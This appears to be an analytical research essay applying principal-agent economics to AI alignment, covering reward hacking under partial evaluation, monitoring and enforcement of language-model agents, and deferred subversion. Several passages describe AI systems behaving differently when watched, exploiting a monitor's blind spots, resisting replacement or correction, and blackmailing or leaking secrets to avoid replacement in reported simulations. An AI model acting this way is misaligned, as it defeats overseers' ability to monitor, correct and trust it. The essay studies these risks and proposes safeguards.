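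The second result is about agents with several tasks. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their workers respond strongly to incentives. If the employer can measure only one task, a bonus for it draws effort away from the others. Teachers paid for test scores, for example, may spend less time on creative problem-solving. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2016) gives the example of a manager who neglects a company's long-term health because his pay depends on short-term cash flow.

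Suppose the agent in the worked example also looks after the principal's equipment whenever the agent isn't working on the project. It doesn't mind doing this, and the principal gains 50 from it but can't measure it. With no bonus, the agent looks after the equipment and the principal gets 20 + 50 = 70. With a bonus of 20, the agent works on the project instead and the principal gets 64. The principal should therefore offer no bonus, even though it can measure the project's success perfectly. If it could hire a second agent to look after the equipment, it could offer the first agent the bonus and get 64 + 50 = 114.

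The same thing can happen gradually inside an AI system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a self-driving car whose designers can easily reward speed but not cooperation with other drivers. Suppose the car's software divides 100 units of effort between the two, and spending x units on either is worth 10√x to the designers. The software gives cooperation a weight of 1, perhaps learned by imitating human drivers, and gives speed a weight of 1 plus whatever reward the designers add. It maximizes the weighted total by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights.

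| Added reward for speed | Effort on speed | Effort on cooperation | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 141 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 134 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 126 |
| 9 | 99 | 1 | 109 |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore advise designers to consider rewarding speed less than they could. In some cases, designers may do best not to reward an easily measured result at all.

### Strongly strategic systems

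Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call their suggestions for strongly strategic systems more speculative, because nobody knows whether or how such systems will develop. They suggest three lines of research.

A 1997 model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole separates the right to decide from the ability to decide well. In the model, an agent has less reason to investigate its options if a well-informed principal may overrule it. Suppose finding a better plan costs the agent $3 and is worth $5 to it if the plan goes ahead. The agent will investigate if the principal always defers to it. If the principal overrules it half the time, the expected benefit falls to $2.50, and the agent won't investigate. The principal may therefore do better by staying uninformed. People who supervise an AI system face a similar trade-off. They need information to intervene, but the system may perform worse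 if it knows they have it. The system may also have a reason to withhold that information.

Michael Spence's 1973 model treats education as a signal of ability. Able workers find education easier than other workers do, so an employer can identify them by offering higher pay to people who have it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI system's willingness to ask for human input could similarly reveal how well aligned it is. Suppose a review of its decisions lowers a well-aligned system's reward by 1 and a badly aligned system's by 10, because people overrule the badly aligned system more often. Adding 5 to the reward for accepting review would attract only the well-aligned system. As they acknowledge, a badly aligned system might ask only about decisions on which it already agrees with people, so designers would have to look at what it asks about as well as how often it asks.

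They also consider what happens when people want to replace a reward function they now regard as mistaken. A strongly strategic system might have to be "bought out". Suppose it expects to score 50 under its current reward function, but only 10 on that same function after the change. It would want at least 40 in compensation to agree. If it could first raise its expected score under the old function to 80, it would want at least 70. Designers should therefore choose the first reward function with later corrections in mind, since it affects how much compensation the system would require. They might also make the system uncertain about its true goal, which would give it a reason to welcome correction.

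These proposals identify incentives that designers should consider, but they don't show that people could offer enough for these incentives to work, especially if the system could take control by force.

### Filling gaps with norms

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put most weight on an idea from legal scholarship. They discuss a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room, where someone later puts a vase in its path. If its reward depends only on moving boxes, the robot will knock the vase over.

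A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she knows it has implied terms. If she breaks the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and culture fill the gap in the contract, and both sides know this when they make the agreement.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need help from norms outside the reward function. They propose that the system learn to predict which actions a community would condemn in a given situation, and count that condemnation against those actions. For example, whether a robot carrying boxes should knock over a vase in its path might depend on whether the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, and on whether the patients believe the vase is sacred. They consider programming a community's values directly into the system as impossible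 as writing a complete contract.

This could help with actions the principal has never thought of. In the worked example, an agent that had found a way to rig the project gained 18 by rigging it and 4 by working honestly. If the agent also subtracted more than 14 for condemnation, it would work honestly. The principal wouldn't need to know that rigging was possible, because the agent would make this subtraction for anything people would condemn.

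The hard part is making the system care about what people will condemn, since even a con artist can predict it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that fines and lost business would be hard to apply to AI systems, and look instead to guilt and shame, which can restrain people even when nobody is watching. Designers would have to build something similar into the system's reward, and could get it wrong. If the reward penalized only the condemnation the system expected to receive, the system could avoid the penalty by hiding what it had done.

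### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the incomplete-contracts approach to language models. It considers a complete contract infeasible because the contract would have to define the right reward for every possible response to every possible input. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work as mostly conceptual. It treats the choice of reward as an optimization problem and offers a method for improving a model's answers while the model is in use. LaCroix uses the principal-agent framework to argue that alignment is a problem of governance, because people disagree about whose interests a system should serve.

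*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) develops the several-task model in detail, though it doesn't cite Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield. In the model, a system divides limited effort among many aspects of quality, but its evaluation covers only some of them. Its behavior depends partly on the evaluation and partly on its designers' real aims, as far as it has absorbed them. The self-driving example above is a special case in which the two influences are equally strong.

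Wang and Huang prove that a system puts less effort than its designers would want into aspects outside the evaluation, provided it puts some effort into every aspect. They also propose an index that compares the weight a system gives each aspect with the weight its designers give it. For example, if the people rating a system's answers have trouble telling an uncomfortable truth from a pleasant mistake, the index predicts that the system will put too much effort into pleasing its users.

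They then argue that the problem gets worse as systems gain more tools, because quality depends on how well the system uses each tool and each pair of tools. With 10 tools, there are 10 + 45 = 55 aspects to check, and with 100 tools there are 5,050. An evaluation that covered five aspects per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools but only 10% with 100.

In Wang and Huang's model, the distortion doesn't have to grow as coverage shrinks, although they conclude that it must. Suppose all aspects matter equally and the designers add a reward of 1 for each aspect they can measure. With the same square-root returns as in the driving example, the designers lose 5% of the achievable value if they can measure half of the aspects, 3.5% if they can measure a tenth, and 0.5% if they can measure a hundredth. The loss shrinks because an evaluation that covers very little has little influence on how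 the system divides its effort. The loss becomes large if the designers reward the few measurable aspects more heavily. If they can measure one aspect in ten and add a reward of 10 for each of those, they lose 45%.

The model also assumes that quality can't fall below zero, so the worst a system can do is produce worthless work. This means the model can't represent an AI system that causes a disaster, though it can explain why one writes long-winded answers.

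Wang and Huang go further in two conjectures. They suggest that above some level of capability, a system would start spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate. Greater capability could then leave the designers worse off. They describe this as an economic version of Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and defects once it is strong, but they say they haven't proved it. As in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper, the argument is stronger for systems that take their evaluation as given than for systems that interfere with it.

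### Designing rewards and forecasting catastrophe

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, writing a year before Hanson's critique, asked how to design rewards, whereas Hanson and his critics argued about how likely a catastrophe is. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper doesn't estimate agency rents, the size of the losses or the chance of disaster. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* mentions neither that paper nor the several-task model. This is a gap in the review, but filling it would not have changed the conclusion.

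A model can be useful for design even if it is useless for forecasting. The designers of the self-driving car benefit from knowing that a strong reward for speed will crowd out cooperation, because they can then test weaker rewards. A forecaster needs to know whether the loss will be 5% or 23%, but in the example that depends entirely on invented weights. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences similarly says that contract theory doesn't necessarily give definitive answers, because the best contract depends on the situation, but that it helps people think clearly about the issues. Carlier and Davidson's complaint that agency models are brittle therefore matters much less to designers, who can adjust a model to their own system.

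The several-task model, which economists had developed by 1991, describes the mechanism in the first part of Christiano's scenario, where easily measured goals crowd out the ones people care about. Hanson was therefore too quick to say that Christiano's fear doesn't fit the literature. But the literature also contains a remedy, which is to weaken the incentive, and employers who pay fixed salaries already use it. Christiano needs to explain why people wouldn't do the same with AI. Competition could be one reason, if companies with stronger rewards for measurable results take customers from companies with weaker ones.

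Hanson asked for a reason to think AI differs from the cases economists have studied, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield provide one. Human agents use shared norms to fill the gaps in their contracts, so the modest losses economists observe may depend on an ability that AI systems lack unless someone builds it. Armstrong made a similar argument about courts. Norms also guide an agent who means well but faces a situation nobody mentioned.

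Hanson could reply that a robot that breaks vases won't sell, so developers will fix the problem without warning from AI safety researchers. That is a good answer for damage that customers notice and have to pay for, but a much weaker one for damage that appears years later or falls on other people.

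## Whether language-model agents fit the model

In 2019 and 2020, Hanson, Christiano and their critics were arguing about systems that nobody had built. Companies now sell AI agents, which use language models to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. In January 2025, OpenAI released its first, Operator, which uses a web browser to order groceries and book flights. Agents like this make it possible to ask whether the usual remedies for agency problems (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) work on AI.

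In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) uses economic theory and the common law of agency to describe the problems that AI agents cause, and argues that the usual remedies might fail. He imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user faces four problems that lawyers and economists already know from human agents.

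- The agent has information that the user lacks, such as what it can do and what it has done so far.
- The instruction doesn't settle what the agent has authority to do, including which website it may use and how it may attract customers.
- The agent may be disloyal, for example by using the user's confidential information to train new AI models.
- The agent may pass work on to other agents, which may collude with one another, and the user will know even less about them.

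The law has rules about all of these. A human agent, for instance, can usually appoint a subagent only if she reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when she can't reach the principal. Under the standard summary of American agency law, a computer program isn't an agent, so Kolt uses these rules as a source of ideas, but he is unsure how to make an AI agent follow them.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, by Paulius Rauba, Simonas Cepenas and Mihaela van der Schaar, is more hopeful. It proposes that AI researchers design rules and rewards for AI agents as economists do for human ones.

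### Incentives

Kolt doubts that bonuses would work on AI agents, because the agents don't by default want money. He finds limited but growing evidence that current systems pursue interests of their own. Designers might be able to give them such interests, but Kolt, following the philosopher Matthew Oliver, warns that this would create the conflict that employers use bonuses to resolve. In the worked example, a system that works without pay leaves the principal with 80. If its designers taught it to value money and dislike effort, the principal would have to offer the bonus of 20 and keep only 64.

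Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense has the wrong motives, but an AI customer service agent that misstates a company's policy may just lack competence. Desai and Riedl (2026) recount in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that when Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in 2025, Claude turned down good offers, fell for tricks about stocking tungsten cubes and sold goods at a loss. These mistakes violate the principal-agent model's assumption that the agent reasons perfectly, and a conflict of interest isn't needed to explain them.

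Suppose an AI agent always tries its best and needs no pay, but copes badly with unfamiliar situations and succeeds only half the time. If a success is worth 100, the principal gets 50 on average. Offering a bonus of 20 for success would cost the principal 10 on average without raising the success rate, whereas training that raised the rate to 0.8 would be worth 30. Desai and Riedl mention a business owner whose AI software quoted customers the wrong prices. He honored the prices and treated the software like a faulty tool, testing it repeatedly to prevent more errors.

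Desai and Riedl think most concerns about AI agents are about specification, or getting software to do what its user wants when nobody can spell that out in full. The designers of a robot vacuum, for example, must keep it from damaging the furniture or spreading dirt around the house. Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to treat such software as a human agent and steer it with incentives and penalties. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for technical ways to do both. In an earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) found that both computer science and the law recognize the problem of incomplete instructions, but that the technical idea of an agent covers only part of the legal one. According to their 2026 article, two of the missing parts are the agent's duty of loyalty and its effects on third parties.

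If Desai and Riedl are right, many alignment failures are not agency problems in the economist's sense, because the software has no interests that compete with its user's. The distinction is not always clear, since a system that pursues a badly written goal can also end up in conflict with the people who wrote it. A more practical test is whether the system's behavior depends on what people can see. A robot vacuum that spreads dirt whether or not anyone is watching does not pose a hidden-action problem, but a system that behaves well only when it predicts that someone will check does, wherever its goal came from.

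Conflicts can also arise between the people an AI agent serves. Phelps and Ranson (2023), in *Of Models and Tin Men*, point out that developers train a model once and then release it to millions of users with different values. OpenAI aligned GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, using judgments from only 40 contractors. Phelps and Ranson therefore consider some conflict between a model's trained values and its users' values unavoidable. Kolt adds that for-profit companies build the most advanced agents and may expect them to serve the companies' commercial interests.

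In such cases, incentives may still work if they apply to the company. Suppose a company earns a commission whenever its shopping agent recommends a certain brand, and trains the agent to favor that brand. Paying the agent to be impartial would achieve nothing, but the company could respond to a fine or the loss of customers. The standard model fits the relationship between user and company quite well, even if it doesn't fit the software.

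### Monitoring

Phelps and Ranson tested how language models behave when the people they serve want different things. They asked GPT-3.5 and the more advanced GPT-4 to buy a car for a customer with $50,000 who preferred an electric vehicle but was open to others. The models could choose a Tesla for $40,000 or a gasoline-powered Porsche for $50,000. The researchers instructed them to act in the customer's best interests, but also to represent Shell, whose profits they were "deeply committed" to maximizing. These instructions stood in for values that a model would normally acquire in training.

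Each model had to write an explanation and then enter its choice on a form. Phelps and Ranson varied who would see the explanation and ran 60 trials per model in each condition. The table shows how often the models chose the Porsche among the trials with a choice recorded in the published results.

| Who would see the explanation | GPT-3.5 chose the Porsche | GPT-4 chose the Porsche |
|---|---|---|
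| Shell and the customer | 41 of 58 (71%) | 60 of 60 |
| Shell only | 39 of 59 (66%) | 60 of 60 |
| The customer only | 0 of 51 | 60 of 60 |
| Neither | 2 of 41 (5%) | 53 of 60 (88%) |

GPT-3.5 favored Shell about two-thirds of the time when Shell would see its explanation, and hardly ever when Shell would not. Most of the missing choices come from the conditions in which Shell would not see the explanation, but they can't account for the difference. Even if GPT-3.5 had chosen the Porsche in every missing trial, its rate in those conditions would have been only 25%.

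Phelps and Ranson's results for GPT-3.5 give little support to their suggestion that transparency could help align models with their users. Whether the customer could see the explanation made hardly any difference, and the customer did best when Shell could not see it. Monitoring worked much as economists would predict if Shell is the principal, but it had almost no effect if the customer is. In every condition, the customer also learned which car the model had chosen, so the model's action was never hidden from the customer.

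Incentives may not explain the result, since nobody rewarded or punished the models. A language model produces each word based on the text before it, and the form asked for the explanation first. An explanation written for Shell could have made the Porsche the natural answer.

GPT-4 chose the Porsche in 233 of its 240 trials. Monitoring could hardly have changed the behavior of a system that followed its corporate instructions so consistently. This result fits Desai and Riedl's view of alignment as specification better than it fits the standard model. In another version of the experiment, the models had to follow OpenAI's ethical guidelines while renting a film for a customer who preferred Nazi propaganda but would settle for a romantic comedy. Every recorded choice was the romantic comedy. Many people would want an agent to override the customer in this case, so a loss to the principal isn't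 always a failure of alignment.

The experiment covers two old models and two simple choices, so it can't show how today's agents respond to monitoring. It also can't show how models respond to pay. Phelps and Ranson suggest that developers could design something like a salesperson's bonus for language models, but they leave testing such incentives to future studies.

Supervising agents in real use is harder than reading a short explanation. Kolt argues that people can't keep up with agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, and that they may struggle to judge decisions such as how to run an online shop. In the earlier example of a rigged project, losing the bonus was enough to deter the agent if inspections caught 70% of rigging. If a person can check only 1% of the agent's work, and so catches only 1% of rigging, deterrence also requires a fine of 1,380, which the agent may have no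 money to pay.

Rauba and colleagues give several reasons why an AI agent's work is hard to observe. The agent may have read documents or used tools that its supervisor never sees. Its decisions depend on internal calculations that nobody can fully interpret, and its stated reasoning may not be the real basis for what it does. In early 2026, when they were writing, models could complete tasks that take a person about five hours, up from about half an hour a year before. Monitoring becomes impractical if checking the work takes longer than doing it.

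A language model that supervises other models will read for longer than a person would, but it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Each agent it supervises can take in just as much, so together they can read more than the supervisor can hold. Rauba and colleagues add that if the supervisor did see everything, there would be much less reason to delegate.

People could use other AI systems as monitors, which Kolt calls promising but possibly perilous, since the monitors may have the same faults as the agents they watch. A monitor's average accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose it recognizes seven out of ten ways of rigging a project, which matches the 70% needed to deter the agent. An agent that knows which three the monitor misses can still use one of them and never get caught. Monitors that make different mistakes would help more than several copies of the same one.

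Desai and Riedl reply to Kolt that software can be monitored better than people can. Kolt partly agrees, noting that designers can make an AI agent keep a detailed record of everything it does, and that researchers can run experiments on it that they could never run on an employee. He recommends such records, along with continuous surveillance and labels that identify when an AI agent is involved. Complete records would make it much easier to find out afterward what went wrong, but they are less useful for stopping an agent that can do serious damage before anyone reads them.

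### Enforcement

A principal can dismiss a bad agent, seek legal penalties, or rely on informal sanctions such as a damaged reputation. Kolt finds all three hard to apply to AI agents. Dismissal may be too disruptive if important work depends on the agent, and a sufficiently capable agent might resist. Fines and prison do not deter a system that values neither money nor freedom. If designers made it value its freedom, they would also give it a reason to resist being switched off.

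Dismissing a bad employee removes that worker and gives the others a reason to behave. Replacing an AI agent that doesn't mind being replaced only removes the bad agent. Removal is still very useful, because a developer that finds a fault in one copy of a system can withdraw or repair every copy, whereas an employer who dismisses a thief learns little about the rest of the staff. But the same fault can do damage in every copy until someone notices it.

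The law can also hold the principal liable. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. The airline refused to honor it and argued before a Canadian tribunal that it wasn't liable for what its agents said. It also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the airline's defense.

Such rulings give principals a reason to be careful with agents that no court can deter. In the rigging example, making the principal pay for all 1,000 of the damage, instead of only 100, would lower the risk it accepts from 24% to 4%. But a principal that can lose at most 300 before going bankrupt will still accept a risk of up to 12%. No company could cover more than a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so liability would provide much less deterrence than it does for a chatbot's mistakes.

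Kolt supports liability but leaves open how courts should divide it among the companies that design an agent, the companies that deploy it and its users. Lawyers have only begun to work this out. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes itself as an initial attempt to apply principal-agent analysis to language-model agents and focuses on American law.

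Desai and Riedl rely more on prevention. AI agents usually act through application programming interfaces (APIs), which determine what requests one program will accept from another. A human travel agent can overspend and face a lawsuit later, but a payment system can decline any charge above an AI agent's limit. Desai and Riedl say such controls are arguably stronger than the law's methods of disciplining people. They note that online retail in the United States, worth more than $1 trillion, already depends on verifying transactions remotely and limiting what automated programs can do.

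Economic theory also includes this remedy. Rauba and colleagues explain that some rules in mechanism design limit which outcomes are possible, while others attach payments to outcomes. Limits can still constrain an AI agent that doesn't care about payments. In the example of the rigged project, a principal that keeps the agent away from the record of results doesn't need to catch or punish rigging.

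But these limits work only if the agent can't get around them. Desai and Riedl themselves describe a chess program that can act beyond the board and might distract its opponent or seize extra computing power to win. A spending limit will stop an ordinary shopping agent from overspending, but it offers little protection against a system that can break into the bank's computers. Carlier and Davidson had the same concern about models that assume an AI system stays confined.

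### Scheming under older names

Rauba and colleagues use scheming as their main example. They claim that scheming is a rational response to imperfect monitoring if a system has conflicting goals, has private information and knows about oversight. They cite simulations by Anthropic as evidence that such conflicts occur. Models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. These results show what some models do once a conflict exists, but not how often conflicts arise in ordinary use.

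The argument also treats AI agents as rational. Rauba and colleagues defend this by pointing out that developers train language models to optimize objectives, so the assumption may fit these models better than it fits people. But training a model to score well doesn't guarantee that it will choose well afterward, as Claude's trouble with the tungsten cubes shows. Economic theory should be a better guide to systems that plan more effectively.

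One term Rauba and colleagues want to replace is "deferred subversion", in which a system behaves well until people trust it with more freedom, then uses that freedom for its own ends. They consider the term unnecessary because they see this as ordinary adverse selection, with the system's true aims as the hidden information.

If they are right, the remedies for hidden information should work. One is screening, as in the earlier example of a review that lowers an aligned system's utility by 1 and a misaligned system's by 10. If being put to work raises either system's utility by 4, only the aligned one will accept the review.

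If the misaligned system also expects to gain 100 later by abusing the access it receives, being put to work is worth 104 to it. It then accepts the review too, so the review no longer distinguishes it from the aligned system. The systems with the most harmful plans therefore have the strongest reason to pass. To deter the misaligned system, the review would have to lower its payoff by more than 104 and the aligned system's by no more than 4.

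"Deferred subversion" is more specific than "adverse selection" because it implies that the hidden trait will matter later and that the worst systems may value trust the most. Economists could add these features to a model of hidden information, but the general term doesn't include them. In the used-car market that Rauba and colleagues use to explain adverse selection, sellers of good cars may leave because buyers won't pay enough. An aligned AI system has no similar reason to withdraw.

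The classification also depends on when the contract begins. Agents hide information before they sign a contract and hide actions afterward, but Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what a contract with an AI system would be. They suggest treating a system's public release as the signing. Deferred subversion then involves both hidden information and hidden action, since the system hides its type before release and misuses its freedom later.

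Even so, the economic model suggests a remedy. If the developer restricts the system's access so that it could gain at most 5 from later abuse, being put to work is worth only 9 to the misaligned system, and the original review is enough to deter it. The developer must set that restriction without knowing what the system plans to do, and keep it in place however well the system behaves, because a system waiting for more access would also behave well.
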